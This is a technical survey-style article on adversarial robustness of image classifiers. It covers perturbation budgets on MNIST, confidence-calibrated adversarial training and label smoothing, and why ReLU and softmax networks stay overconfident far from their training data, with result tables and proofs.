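On MNIST, the L∞ limit is 0.5. If a digit is drawn in pure white (1) on pure black (0), a budget of 0.4 can darken the strokes to 0.6 and lighten the background to 0.4. Every stroke pixel is still brighter than every background pixel, and a threshold of 0.5 recovers the digit exactly, so the failure of ordinary adversarial training at 0.4 is genuine. At a budget of 0.5, an attack can turn every digit in the test set into the same uniform grey square. If the classifier accepts that square as a 3, it counts as a confident error for every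 digit that is not a 3, or about nine tenths of the test set.

The limit works differently under the L2 norm, where changing a pixel from black to white adds 1 to the squared distance. An L2 budget of 3 therefore allows nine such changes, which is rarely enough to turn one digit into another. Florian Tramèr has pointed out that researchers tested one MNIST detector with an L2 budget of 8.9. That budget allows 79 such changes, and it exceeds the average distance from an MNIST image to the nearest image of another class. For a typical image, the allowed set then includes an ordinary digit with a different label. If the classifier accepts this digit and labels it correctly, the test counts an error, and if it rejects the digit, it is refusing good input. A low reported error at such a budget is a reason to suspect that the attack was weak.

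Overlapping labels also harm training. Stutz and colleagues prove this with a problem that has only two inputs, a distance $\varepsilon$ apart, with different labels. A classifier could label both correctly. But adversarial training with budget $\varepsilon$ lets the attacker turn each input into the other, so the classifier minimises its worst-case loss by giving both the same label. It then gets the rarer input wrong every time. If that input makes up 30% of the data, the error is 30% even without an attack. Training on half clean and half adversarial examples does not help.

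Once perturbations can change the true class, counting errors against the original label also rewards the wrong behaviour. A classifier that still answers "3" after the attacker has changed the image into an 8 counts as robust. Jacobsen and colleagues call this fault excessive invariance and trace it to robustness within a norm ball, and Stutz and colleagues connect their own result to that work. A test that goes beyond the label-preserving range therefore needs either new labels from people who look at the altered images, or inputs such as noise and uniform grey, which a classifier should clearly reject.

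## The view that the training labels are at fault

Using the original label causes problems in training as well as in testing. Adversarial training assigns the clean image's label to every attacked image with full confidence, however large the perturbation. Stutz and colleagues hypothesise that this is why robustness often does not extend beyond the ε-ball.

The argument for this view concerns what a network can sensibly predict beyond the edge of the training ball. Suppose adversarial training succeeds, so that a digit classifier confidently answers "3" within 0.3 of every 3 and "8" within 0.3 of every 8. If both regions kept growing, they would eventually meet. The uniform grey square is 0.5 away from any black-and-white 3 or 8, so no confident answer there can agree with both. The classifier therefore has to switch from one confident answer to another somewhere between the classes, and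 an attacker only needs to get past that point. A uniform prediction, which gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1, can extend outwards from every training image without this conflict, because the predictions agree where the regions meet. If training made the prediction uniform at the edge of the ball, it could stay uniform further out in every direction, and a confidence threshold would reject whatever an attacker found there.

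Stutz and colleagues illustrate this by gradually blending a handwritten 2 into a 7. Their adversarially trained network is highly confident throughout, even where the image looks like neither digit. The network trained with confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT) is confident only close to the two originals and gives nearly uniform predictions in between.

But CCAT's loss has no term for points outside the balls either. The method relies on the network's low confidence extending beyond the balls without training there, and only experiments can show whether it does.

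### How CCAT sets the labels

CCAT leaves half of each training batch clean, with its ordinary labels, so that the network learns the classes. For each image in the other half, it runs PGD for 40 steps to search for the perturbation that gives some wrong class the highest probability. The search starts either at the clean image or at a random perturbation of any size up to the budget, so the network trains on perturbations of many sizes.

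CCAT then measures the perturbation $\delta$ that the attack returned and mixes the true label with the uniform distribution over the $K$ classes:

$$\tilde{y} = \lambda(\delta)\,\mathrm{onehot}(y) + \big(1-\lambda(\delta)\big)\frac{1}{K}$$

Here $\mathrm{onehot}(y)$ is the ordinary label, which puts probability 1 on the true class and 0 on the others. The weight $\lambda$ shrinks as the perturbation grows:

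$$\lambda(\delta) = \Big(1-\min\big(1,\ \|\delta\|_\infty/\varepsilon\big)\Big)^{\rho}$$

The exponent $\rho$ sets how fast the weight $\lambda$ on the true label falls as the perturbation grows. Stutz and colleagues use $\rho = 10$ in their main experiments. For a perturbation of a tenth of the budget, $\lambda$ is $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. With ten classes, the true class gets this weight plus a tenth of the remaining 0.65, for a total of about 0.41. The table compares this decay with a linear one, also for ten classes.

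| Perturbation as a share of the budget | True-class target, ρ = 1 | True-class target, ρ = 10 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With $\rho = 10$, the target is already almost uniform at half the budget. The training loss is the cross-entropy with the mixed label, $-\sum_k \tilde{y}_k \log p_k$, which is lowest when the network's output equals the target. The loss therefore rises if the network is more or less confident in the true class than the target, whereas with an ordinary label it always falls as that confidence increases.

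The true-class target falls steeply even for tiny changes to an image. On SVHN and CIFAR-10 the budget is 0.03, and neighbouring brightness levels in a stored image are about 0.004 apart, or 13% of the budget. Changing pixels by one level lowers the target to about 0.32. The confidence threshold for CCAT on SVHN was about 0.6, so a network that matched its targets exactly would reject an image with changes that no one could see.

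At the full budget, the training target no longer favours the true class. CCAT therefore does not train the classifier to label strongly attacked images correctly and relies entirely on rejecting them. Without a rejection threshold, its worst-case error at the training budget was 97.8% on SVHN and 96.7% on CIFAR-10.

### Two inputs within reach of each other

Stutz and colleagues also argue that hard labels cost accuracy, and they prove it for the two-input problem described earlier, in which an attacker can turn either input into the other. Call the inputs A and B, with labels *a* and *b*, and let A make up a share $p_0$ of the data. Their proposition states that the best possible classifier under CCAT makes no errors on clean data if

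$$\lambda(\varepsilon) < \min\left\{\frac{p_0}{1-p_0},\ \frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right\}$$

The condition follows from adding up what the network sees at A. Clean copies of A arrive with weight $p_0$ and label *a*. Attacked copies of B arrive with weight $1-p_0$ and a mixed label that gives *b* a share of $(1+\lambda)/2$ and *a* a share of $(1-\lambda)/2$. The network answers *a* if the total for *a* is larger:

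$$p_0 + (1-p_0)\frac{1-\lambda}{2} > (1-p_0)\frac{1+\lambda}{2}$$

This simplifies to $\lambda < p_0/(1-p_0)$, and the same calculation at B gives the other half of the condition. If A makes up 30% of the data, $\lambda(\varepsilon)$ must be below 3/7, or about 0.43. CCAT sets $\lambda(\varepsilon)$ to zero at the full budget, so the condition always holds. The network then gives the right answer at A with confidence 0.65 and at B with confidence 0.85.

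Ordinary adversarial training on batches that are half clean corresponds to $\lambda = 1$, which never meets the condition. At A, the attacked copies of B have the label *b* with weight 0.7 and outweigh the clean copies of A, so the classifier labels both inputs *b*.

The proposition covers only accuracy, although Stutz and colleagues present this as a case where CCAT achieves both accuracy and robustness. An attacker can replace A with B, and the CCAT classifier will classify the result as *b* with confidence 0.85, higher than its confidence on a clean A. Because the attacked A is identical to B, any confidence threshold that accepts clean copies of both inputs will also accept the attacked one, and no accurate classifier could do better.

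The proposition also applies only if the ε-ball reaches an image of another class. This is unlikely on MNIST with a budget of 0.3, since two different digits nearly always have some pixel that is white in one and black in the other, so they are about 1 apart. CCAT is still more accurate than ordinary adversarial training on real data, whatever the cause. On CIFAR-10, without rejection, the clean error was 16.6% with ordinary adversarial training, 10.1% with CCAT and 8.3% with no adversarial training.

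### Results beyond the training attack

For the main experiments, Stutz and colleagues trained a ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, on each dataset. They used only L∞ attacks in training and then attacked the first 1,000 test images. The figures below are thresholded robust errors in per cent, based on the worst of seven attacks on each image. "Half-clean" is ordinary adversarial training with the same mix of clean and attacked images as CCAT, and "all attacked" is ordinary adversarial training on attacked images only.

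| Dataset | Training method | Training budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| MNIST, 0.3 and 0.4 | Half-clean | 1.7 | 100.0 |
| MNIST, 0.3 and 0.4 | All attacked | 1.7 | 100.0 |
| MNIST, 0.3 and 0.4 | TRADES | 4.0 | 99.9 |
| MNIST, 0.3 and 0.4 | CCAT | 7.4 | 11.9 |
| SVHN, 0.03 and 0.06 | Half-clean | 56.0 | 88.4 |
| SVHN, 0.03 and 0.06 | All attacked | 48.3 | 87.1 |
| SVHN, 0.03 and 0.06 | CCAT | 39.1 | 53.1 |
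| CIFAR-10, 0.03 and 0.06 | Half-clean | 62.7 | 93.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 and 0.06 | All attacked | 59.9 | 90.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 and 0.06 | TRADES | 43.5 | 81.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 and 0.06 | CCAT | 68.4 | 92.4 |

The MNIST results fit the hypothesis best. All the other methods collapse when the budget grows by a third, while CCAT's error rises by only 4.5 percentage points. At the training budget, however, CCAT's error is about four times that of ordinary adversarial training. On SVHN, CCAT does better than ordinary adversarial training at both budgets, although doubling the budget still adds 14 points to its error. On CIFAR-10, it does worse at the training budget and about the same at the larger one.

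CCAT did much better in most of the other tests. Each cell below gives the error for half-clean adversarial training first and for CCAT second, at the budgets listed in the previous section.

| Test | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| L2 | 81.5 / 0.3 | 99.4 / 29.0 | 98.4 / 52.2 |
| L1 | 24.6 / 1.8 | 99.5 / 31.7 | 98.4 / 58.8 |
| L0 | 23.9 / 14.8 | 73.6 / 3.5 | 74.4 / 23.0 |
| Adversarial frame | 73.7 / 0.2 | 33.6 / 3.7 | 78.7 / 66.1 |
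| Attack started from noise | 100.0 / 0.0 | 86.3 / 0.0 | 75.0 / 0.0 |
| Ordinary corruptions | 12.6 / 5.7 | not tested | 16.2 / 8.5 |

The L2 errors reported for CCAT on SVHN and CIFAR-10 are too low. The L2 budget of 2 allows every perturbation that the L∞ attack could use at the training budget, so a perfect L2 attack would find at least as many confident errors. The actual L2 attack found many more against ordinary adversarial training, but against CCAT the error fell from 39.1% to 29.0% on SVHN and from 68.4% to 52.2% on CIFAR-10. It must therefore have missed confident errors that the L∞ attack found on the same images. The true L2 errors are probably at least about 39% and 68%. CCAT would still do much better than ordinary adversarial training, but its apparent lead over TRADES on CIFAR-10, where TRADES had an L2 error of 70.9%, could disappear.

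The attacks that start from noise test how far low confidence extends from the data. CCAT rejected all of these images on all three datasets, while ordinary adversarial training accepted at least three quarters of them. The attacker could change each pixel of a random image by at most 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on the other two datasets, so the test shows that CCAT has low confidence near noise. It doesn't rule out confident errors in the large space between noise and real images.

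CCAT's results on corrupted images depend heavily on rejection. It rejected every CIFAR-10 image with certain kinds of added noise, such as Gaussian noise, which gave it an error of zero on them. Ordinary adversarial training had an error of roughly 15% on such images after rejection. But rejection doesn't help a user who needs an answer. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *What Are Effective Labels for Augmented Data?*, tested CCAT on corrupted CIFAR-10 images without rejection. It classified 68.9% of them correctly, compared with 76.0% for a network with no adversarial training and 83.9% for ordinary adversarial training. They used a different network and a smaller training budget of 0.01, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable, but theirs suggest that CCAT rejects many images that another network would classify correctly.

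### Why the larger budget defeats CCAT on CIFAR-10

Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that CCAT "has more difficulties" with large L∞ perturbations on CIFAR-10, but they do not test any explanation for this. They measured error by taking the worst case for each image over all the attacks not used in training. CCAT's error was 23.9% on MNIST, 61.1% on SVHN and 94.8% on CIFAR-10. Leaving out the attack with the larger L∞ budget reduced the CIFAR-10 figure to 77.6%, while the errors of the rival methods hardly changed and stayed above 93%.

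On CIFAR-10, CCAT already has an error of 68.4% at the training budget, so for most images low confidence doesn't fill the training ball, and the network has little to extend beyond it. The result is therefore weak evidence against the idea that low confidence extends outwards where a network has learned it, and stronger evidence that this training procedure failed to produce it. One likely reason is that the training attack ran for only 40 steps, while the main test attack ran for 1,000 and had several starting points. A network could learn to give low confidence at the points a short search finds and still give high confidence at others nearby. Training with a longer search would test this.

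The threshold is another possible cause, but it explains little of the failure. The 99% rule set it at only 0.40 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.60 on SVHN and 0.85 on MNIST, because some correct answers on clean CIFAR-10 images have low confidence. An attacker therefore needs less confidence in a wrong class to get past it. But when Stutz and colleagues raised the threshold until it rejected up to 5% of correct answers, the error at the larger budget fell only from 92.4% to 89.3%. Most of the wrong answers must have had confidence well above the original threshold.

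Network size may matter too. TRADES had a much lower error than CCAT at both L∞ budgets, but its CIFAR-10 network was more than ten times as large and trained only on attacked images. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 from Mądry and colleagues had errors of 45.1% and 84.5%. The small ResNet-20 trained only on attacked images had errors of 59.9% and 90.3%, much closer to CCAT's. It is unclear from these results how much of TRADES's advantage comes from its method and how much from its network's size, since Stutz and colleagues did not train CCAT on a larger network or TRADES on a smaller one.

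The comparison with half-clean training avoids this problem because the networks are the same. The larger-budget errors are close, at 92.4% and 93.7%, but they include mistakes on clean images, and CCAT makes fewer of those. The false positive rate, which excludes them, was 83.9% for CCAT and 78.6% for half-clean training. By that measure, changing the labels made the network easier to fool at the larger budget.

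The breakdown by attack is also a reason for caution about the more favourable results. At the larger budget on CIFAR-10, the attack that follows CCAT's gradients reached an error of 72.6%, while the attacks without gradient access together reached 87.4%. Attacks with more information should do better, so the gradients were probably misleading. If the researchers had used only the gradient attack, the error would have seemed to rise only modestly beyond the training budget. On SVHN the gradient attack did better, as expected, with 45.2% against 7.2% for the others, but that doesn't prove that it found every error.

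### Testing whether the labels are the cause

CCAT differs from ordinary adversarial training in both its attack and its labels, so either could explain a better result. To separate the two, Stutz and colleagues trained another network with CCAT's attack, which maximises confidence in a wrong class, but with ordinary hard labels. The table gives thresholded robust errors, in per cent, under the confidence-maximising attack at the training budget of 0.03.

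| Training on half-clean batches | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary attack, hard labels | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| CCAT's attack, hard labels | 52.5 | 61.5 |
| CCAT's attack, mixed labels (ρ = 10) | 38.5 | 63.0 |

On SVHN, changing the attack reduced the error by 2.4 points, and changing the labels reduced it by another 14 points. The second reduction is the most direct evidence that the labels matter. Neither change reduced the error on CIFAR-10. The pattern was not specific to $\rho = 10$, since CCAT had a lower error than both hard-label networks on SVHN and a higher error than both on CIFAR-10 at all seven values tested, from 1 to 12.

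Small differences in this experiment are weak evidence. On SVHN, raising $\rho$ from 6 to 8 increased the error from 32.8% to 42.3%, although the two sets of labels are very similar. Variation between training runs, or in how well the attack worked on each network, could easily explain that increase. The experiment also tested no budget larger than the one used in training. The most important claim here concerns larger budgets, where Stutz and colleagues did not separate the effect of the labels from that of the attack.

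Networks with no adversarial training are a harder problem for the hypothesis. They were never trained to be confident on attacked images, so if hard labels on those images were the main source of overconfidence, they should be less confident far from the data than adversarially trained networks. But when attacks started from noise, the ordinary network accepted at least as many images as the half-clean adversarially trained network. The rates were 100% for both on MNIST, 87.1% versus 86.3% on SVHN, and 83.3% versus 75.0% on CIFAR-10.

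Most of the overconfidence that adversarially trained networks show away from the data therefore seems to carry over from ordinary training. The evidence for CCAT supports the narrower claim that teaching a network to be unsure near its training images can make it unsure further away. That could be true whatever made the network overconfident to begin with.

### Softening every label by the same amount

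A simpler way to avoid full confidence is label smoothing, which takes a fixed share $\alpha$ of the label and spreads it evenly over all the classes:

$$\tilde{y} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{onehot}(y) + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

Fixed label smoothing with $\alpha = 0.1$ and ten classes assigns 0.91 to the true class and 0.01 to each of the others, whether the perturbation is tiny or uses the whole budget. This lowers the target confidence but doesn't train the network to become less confident as the perturbation grows. By Stutz and colleagues' reasoning, it should do little to extend robustness, because a prediction of 0.91 causes nearly the same conflict between classes as a prediction of 1.

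Qin and colleagues compared the approaches on CIFAR-10 with a large network and an L∞ training budget of 0.01. Their own method, AutoLabel, builds on label smoothing but learns how soft the labels should be. During training it draws a different budget for each attack, sorts the budgets into ten ranges and keeps a separate true-class target for each range. After every pass through the training data, it attacks held-out images in the same way and updates each target:

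$$\tilde{y}_{\text{new}} = \tilde{y}_{\text{old}} - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{ECE} \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\mathrm{conf} - \mathrm{acc})$$

In this formula, $\alpha$ is a step size, ECE is the expected calibration error, and conf and acc are the average confidence and accuracy on the attacked held-out images. For example, if the network is right 60% of the time with an average confidence of 0.8, and the calibration error is 0.2, a step size of 0.5 lowers a target of 0.9 to 0.8. The target cannot fall below the network's accuracy. AutoLabel thus keeps as much confidence as the network's accuracy on held-out images justifies, whereas CCAT reduces confidence by a fixed formula, even on attacked images that the network could have learned to classify.

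Their results, in per cent, cover clean images and images with ordinary corruptions:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Calibration error on corrupted images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No adversarial training | 95.6 | 76.0 | 15.8 |
| Hard labels, one budget | 93.6 | 83.9 | 10.5 |
| Hard labels, varied budgets | 94.3 | 84.5 | 10.0 |
| Fixed smoothing | 93.1 | 83.5 | 7.9 |
| CCAT | 93.2 | 68.9 | 9.9 |
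| AutoLabel | 94.6 | 83.6 | 6.5 |

Varying the budget while keeping hard labels barely improved calibration, so most of AutoLabel's gain comes from its labels. Fixed smoothing, set to only 0.02, achieved more than half of AutoLabel's gain. The comparison disadvantages CCAT because calibration error penalises underconfidence as much as overconfidence, and CCAT's targets are meant to make the network underconfident on altered images so that a threshold can reject them.

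Qin and colleagues also measured accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.03, again without rejection. With training at the same budget, hard labels gave 47.6%, fixed smoothing 52.3% and CCAT 0%. The zero matches what Stutz and colleagues found without a threshold, so it confirms how CCAT works but doesn't measure how well it rejects. With a training budget of 0.1, smoothing did worse than hard labels, at 36.2% against 42.6%. In all these tests the training budget was at least as large as the test budget, so they don't show whether AutoLabel or fixed smoothing would reduce confident errors under an attack stronger than the training attack.

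Part of the 4.7-point gain from fixed smoothing may also come from measuring robustness with PGD. Cheng, Lei and colleagues (2020) observed in *CAT* that networks trained with smoothed labels tend to withstand PGD better than the Carlini–Wagner attack, which works on the logits. PGD may be missing some adversarial examples, as with the vanishing gradients described earlier, so a comparison of hard and soft labels needs several different attacks.

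### Softening labels by perturbation size, difficulty or class

Cheng and colleagues developed their method, customised adversarial training, at the same time as CCAT. Its label smoothing varies between images, although Stutz and colleagues describe it as fixed. Each training image has its own budget $\varepsilon_i$, which starts at zero and grows for as long as the attack fails. The smoothing share is $c\,\varepsilon_i$, where $c$ is a constant, so images that withstand larger perturbations get softer labels. Cheng and colleagues' reasoning partly resembles that of Stutz and colleagues. They argue that if an attack moves an image exactly onto the boundary between two classes, a good classifier should give each class a probability of one half instead of assigning full confidence to the original class.

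But the two methods use the softer labels for different purposes. Cheng and colleagues still want the network to classify attacked images correctly, so they keep some preference for the true class and don't rely on rejection. They reported 73% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with a budget of 8/255 and 71% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, against 58.6% and 56.8% for the best earlier network. These accuracies at a standard budget don't show whether the remaining errors are confident or what happens when the budget grows.

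Recent work has mostly based how much it softens labels on something other than the size of an adversarial perturbation. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) smooth labels in proportion to how hard each training image is to learn. They compared the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest CIFAR-10 training images. Late in adversarial training, accuracy on the hard images started to rise as accuracy on attacked test images began to fall quickly. Accuracy on the easy images did not change in this way. The effect grew with the training budget, which suggests that the network was memorising the labels of hard images instead of learning anything useful for new ones. Full confidence in those labels therefore does harm inside the perturbation ball, separately from any effect outside it.

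Lee and colleagues' rule gives the softest labels to the hardest images. Customised adversarial training does the reverse, because an image close to a class boundary keeps a small budget and therefore a sharp label. The two approaches conflict less than they seem to, because their budgets differ. When all images share one budget, an attack can push a hard image well past the boundary, where its original label is a poor guide, but when each image has its own budget, the attack stops near the boundary. However, *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) found a benefit in sharper labels for hard cases even with standard adversarial training. Setting the smoothing to 0.05 for hard classes and 0.35 for easy ones made robustness more even across classes than using 0.2 for all. That paper varied labels by class to make robustness fairer, whereas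 Lee and colleagues varied them by image to raise overall robustness, so both could be right.

*Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) also matched softness to the strength of a change, but for random changes, softening labels according to how much cropping, erasing or noise an image had undergone. This usually helped when training used one kind of distortion. With several in a row, the benefit shrank, and softer labels mostly reduced robustness. A likely reason is that the method multiplies the reductions. If two distortions each cut the true-class target to 0.7, the combined target is 0.49, even when a person could still easily recognise the image. CCAT avoids this problem because it measures the whole perturbation once, but its rapid decay could also make labels softer than the image warrants.

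At least one group has gone back to fixed smoothing. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) is about federated training, in which several participants train a shared network without pooling their data. An earlier scheme set label values by the type of training example and the perturbation limit. The paper replaces that scheme with a single softened label for clean, noisy and attacked images.

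*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) notes that many soft-label variants of adversarial training raise robust accuracy and reduce robust overfitting (the late drop in test robustness that Lee and colleagues studied), but that the field has no unified explanation for why soft labels help. One possible explanation is that they smooth the adversarial loss, which has nothing to do with confidence outside the ball. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) proves that soft labels lower a bound on how sharply this loss can change, and uses them to stabilise fast training against L0 attacks. It also points out that TRADES uses a kind of soft label, since its target for an attacked image is the network's own prediction on the clean one. That target does not become more uniform as the perturbation grows, so the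 good results of TRADES on CIFAR-10 do not support the idea that labels must become uniform at the edge of the ball.

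## The view that linear units and softmax outputs are at fault

Networks with no adversarial training are already overconfident away from their data, so some researchers look for the cause in the parts they share with adversarially trained networks. Most classifiers alternate layers of weighted sums with simple, nearly linear units and end with a softmax. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that such a network responds to an attack much as a purely linear classifier would: its scores keep changing at a steady rate as the attacker pushes an input in one direction. If they are right, an attacker with a larger budget can push the input past the boundary between two classes and then on towards full confidence in the wrong one.

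### How small changes add up

The effect is exact for a linear classifier with two classes. Its score is a weighted sum of the $n$ inputs, $s(x) = w^\top x + b$, and equals the logit of the right class minus the logit of the wrong one. Softmax then gives the right class a probability of $1/(1+e^{-s})$. An attacker with an L∞ budget of $\varepsilon$ does the most damage by changing every input by the full budget, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. This lowers the score by

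$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i| = \varepsilon\,m\,n$$

where $m$ is the average absolute weight. The L∞ norm of the perturbation is $\varepsilon$ however many inputs there are, but its effect on the score grows with their number.

If the score starts at 4 and the absolute weights add up to 100, the weights on a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values average only 0.033 in absolute size.

| Budget | Score | Answer | Confidence |
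|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 0 | 4 | right | 98% |
| 0.03 | 1 | right | 73% |
| 0.04 | 0 | tie | 50% |
| 0.06 | −2 | wrong | 88% |
| 0.10 | −6 | wrong | 99.8% |

A confidence threshold of 0.9 would reject this input for budgets between about 0.018 and 0.062. At larger budgets it would accept the wrong answer. At a budget of 0.10, the classifier is more confident in the wrong answer than it was in the right answer on the clean image, so no threshold can accept the right answer and reject the wrong one.

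The attack does its damage by choosing the sign of each change so that the effects add up. If the signs were random, most of the effects would cancel. With equal weights, random changes of 0.10 would typically move the score by about 0.18, compared with 10 for the aligned attack. This explains why training on random noise is a poor defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on images with random noise of plus or minus $\varepsilon$ on every pixel, and the gradient-sign attack still fooled it on 86.2% of images, with an average confidence of 97.3%.

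They also tested a real linear classifier, which told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Under the gradient-sign attack with a budget of 0.25, the error rate was 99%. For a linear classifier this attack is the best possible one within the budget, because the gradient is the same everywhere. The inner maximum in adversarial training therefore has an exact solution, and training minimises the average of

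$$\log\Big(1+e^{\,\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - s(x)}\Big)$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights and $s(x)$ is again the score in favour of the right class. The loss rewards a high score at distance $\varepsilon$, but the score keeps falling at the same rate beyond it. Suppose training cuts the summed weights from 100 to 40 and leaves the starting score at 4. The classifier is now right at a budget of 0.06, with 83% confidence. At 0.20 it is wrong with 98% confidence. For a linear classifier, then, adversarial training can move the confident errors to a larger budget but can't remove them.

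### Deep networks that behave linearly

Deep networks are nonlinear, but designers usually keep their units close to linear because this makes training easier. The most common unit, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Goodfellow and colleagues mostly used maxout units, which output the largest of several weighted sums. They moved an image of a handwritten 4 along the gradient-sign direction and plotted the ten logits of a maxout network with no adversarial training. The logits followed nearly straight segments, the wrong answers stayed the same over a wide range of budgets, and the predictions became more extreme as the budget grew.

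One image is weak evidence, but "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports a second experiment that supports the same reading. Adversarial examples made for a deep maxout network were given to two simpler classifiers, one linear and one built from radial basis units, which respond to distance instead of to a weighted sum. When the linear classifier and the maxout network both misclassified an image, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The radial basis network agreed with the maxout network on 54.3% of the images they both got wrong. Guessing at random among the nine wrong classes would give about 11%. Many of the deep network's errors are therefore the ones a linear classifier would make.

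A network with a hidden layer, unlike a linear classifier, can represent a function that is flat around each training image and still separates the classes, so the linear argument doesn't imply that deep networks must fail. Even a function made of linear pieces can be nearly flat within the perturbation budget used in training and steep beyond it. Adversarial training can exploit this, as shown by the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, whose accuracy drops sharply just past that budget. The linear argument therefore explains what happens once an attack leaves the region that training has flattened better than it explains where the errors begin.

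Softmax adds another difficulty because its probabilities must sum to 1, which means it can represent uncertainty only by spreading them evenly. To measure how much this matters, Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of pure Gaussian noise to several MNIST classifiers and counted an error whenever any digit received a probability above 0.5.

| Classifier | Error rate on noise | Average confidence on errors |
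|---|---:|---:|
| Maxout network with softmax | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with a separate yes-or-no output per digit | 68% | 87.9% |
| Linear classifier with softmax | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Radial basis network | 0% | none to average |

Unlike softmax outputs, separate outputs can all be low at once, and using them removed almost a third of the errors. Most of the errors remained, so softmax seems to be the smaller part of the problem. The test is extreme because about two thirds of the values in this noise lie outside the range of a real image.

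### What happens far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) turned this kind of observation into a theorem in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. It covers networks built from fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLU units and the usual kinds of pooling. Take almost any input $x$ and multiply it by a growing factor $\alpha$. Writing $f_k$ for the logit of class $k$, the network's confidence tends to 1:

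$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty}\;\max_k\;\frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(\alpha x)}} = 1$$

The proof uses the fact that each ReLU is either on or off. Once we know which units are on, the network computes $f(x) = Vx + a$, with a fixed matrix $V$ and vector $a$. Inputs that turn the same units on form a linear region, and a finite network has finitely many regions. Each region is convex, so it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. A ray from the origin therefore cannot leave a region and return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves.

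From that point on, every logit is a straight line in $\alpha$, with slope $\langle v_k, x\rangle$, where $v_k$ is the row of $V$ for class $k$. As $\alpha$ grows, the gap between the logit with the largest slope and the others widens, so the softmax confidence in that class approaches 1. Suppose three classes have slopes of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and zero intercepts. At $\alpha = 10$ the logits are 5, 3 and 1, and the confidence is 0.87. At $\alpha = 30$ they are 15, 9 and 3, and the confidence is 0.998.

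The theorem's one condition is that no two classes share the same row of $V$ in any region, since two such classes could tie for the steepest slope. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak for a normally trained network. The theorem would not apply to a network whose rows coincided in all the regions that extend to infinity, but they regard how to train such a network as an open question.

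The theorem does not depend on the training data, the labels or the loss, so it also applies to a ReLU network after adversarial training or CCAT. Softer labels therefore cannot keep such a network's confidence low at every distance.

### Why temperature scaling does not help

The usual repair for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant $T$ before the softmax. The developer picks the $T$ that best matches confidence to accuracy on held-out data. In the three-class example, $T = 5$ turns the logits at $\alpha = 150$ into 15, 9 and 3, so the network still reaches a confidence of 0.998, but five times further out.

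Temperature scaling doesn't help near the data either. In the two-class example, $T = 2$ lowers the confidence on the clean image from 98% to 88% and the confidence in the wrong answer at a budget of 0.10 from 99.8% to 95%, so the wrong answer still has the higher confidence. With two classes, dividing the logits by a constant never changes which of two inputs has the higher confidence, so any threshold applied after scaling rejects the same inputs as some threshold applied before it. With more classes the order can change, but temperature scaling still uses the same constant for familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

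Hein and colleagues draw the same conclusion about rejection rules based on softmax confidence. Such a rule accepts the distant inputs in their theorem because the classifier is as confident on them as on any real image. They argue that only changing the architecture can remove the problem completely.

### Radial basis networks

Radial basis networks are the natural alternative, because their response fades with distance. In the version that Hein and colleagues analyse, each logit is a sum of bumps centred on the $N$ training inputs $c_i$, with a weight $w_{ki}$ for each class and bump:

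$$f_k(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_{ki}\,\exp\big(-\gamma\,\|x-c_i\|_2^2\big)$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets how quickly each bump fades. Far from every training input all the bumps are close to zero, so all the logits are too, and softmax gives every class nearly the same probability. Their second theorem states how far is far enough. Let $r$ be the distance to the nearest training input, and let $A$ be the largest value, over all pairs of classes, of the summed absolute differences between their weights. With $K$ classes, every probability lies within $\eta$ of $1/K$ whenever

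$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\left(\frac{A}{\log(1+K\eta)}\right)$$

With ten classes, $A = 100$ and $\gamma = 1$, every probability is between 0.09 and 0.11 at any distance above 2.64. This threshold grows slowly with the weights because it depends on them through a logarithm.

Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a shallow radial basis network on MNIST. The gradient-sign attack with a budget of 0.25 fooled it on 55.4% of images, but its average confidence on those errors was only 1.2%, against 60.6% on clean images. Its confidence can fall below 10% because it gives each of the ten digits a separate probability, and these need not sum to 1. A linear softmax classifier under the same attack had an error rate of 99.9% and an average confidence of 79.3%. On these figures, a confidence threshold would catch most of the radial basis network's errors.

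However, the attack was a weak test of confidence because it takes one step away from the true class without aiming for a confident wrong answer. An attacker who moved the image towards the stored pattern of another digit would raise the confidence in that digit. The 1.2% confidence therefore describes only the errors that this crude attack found, and the worst errors within the perturbation budget may be far more confident.

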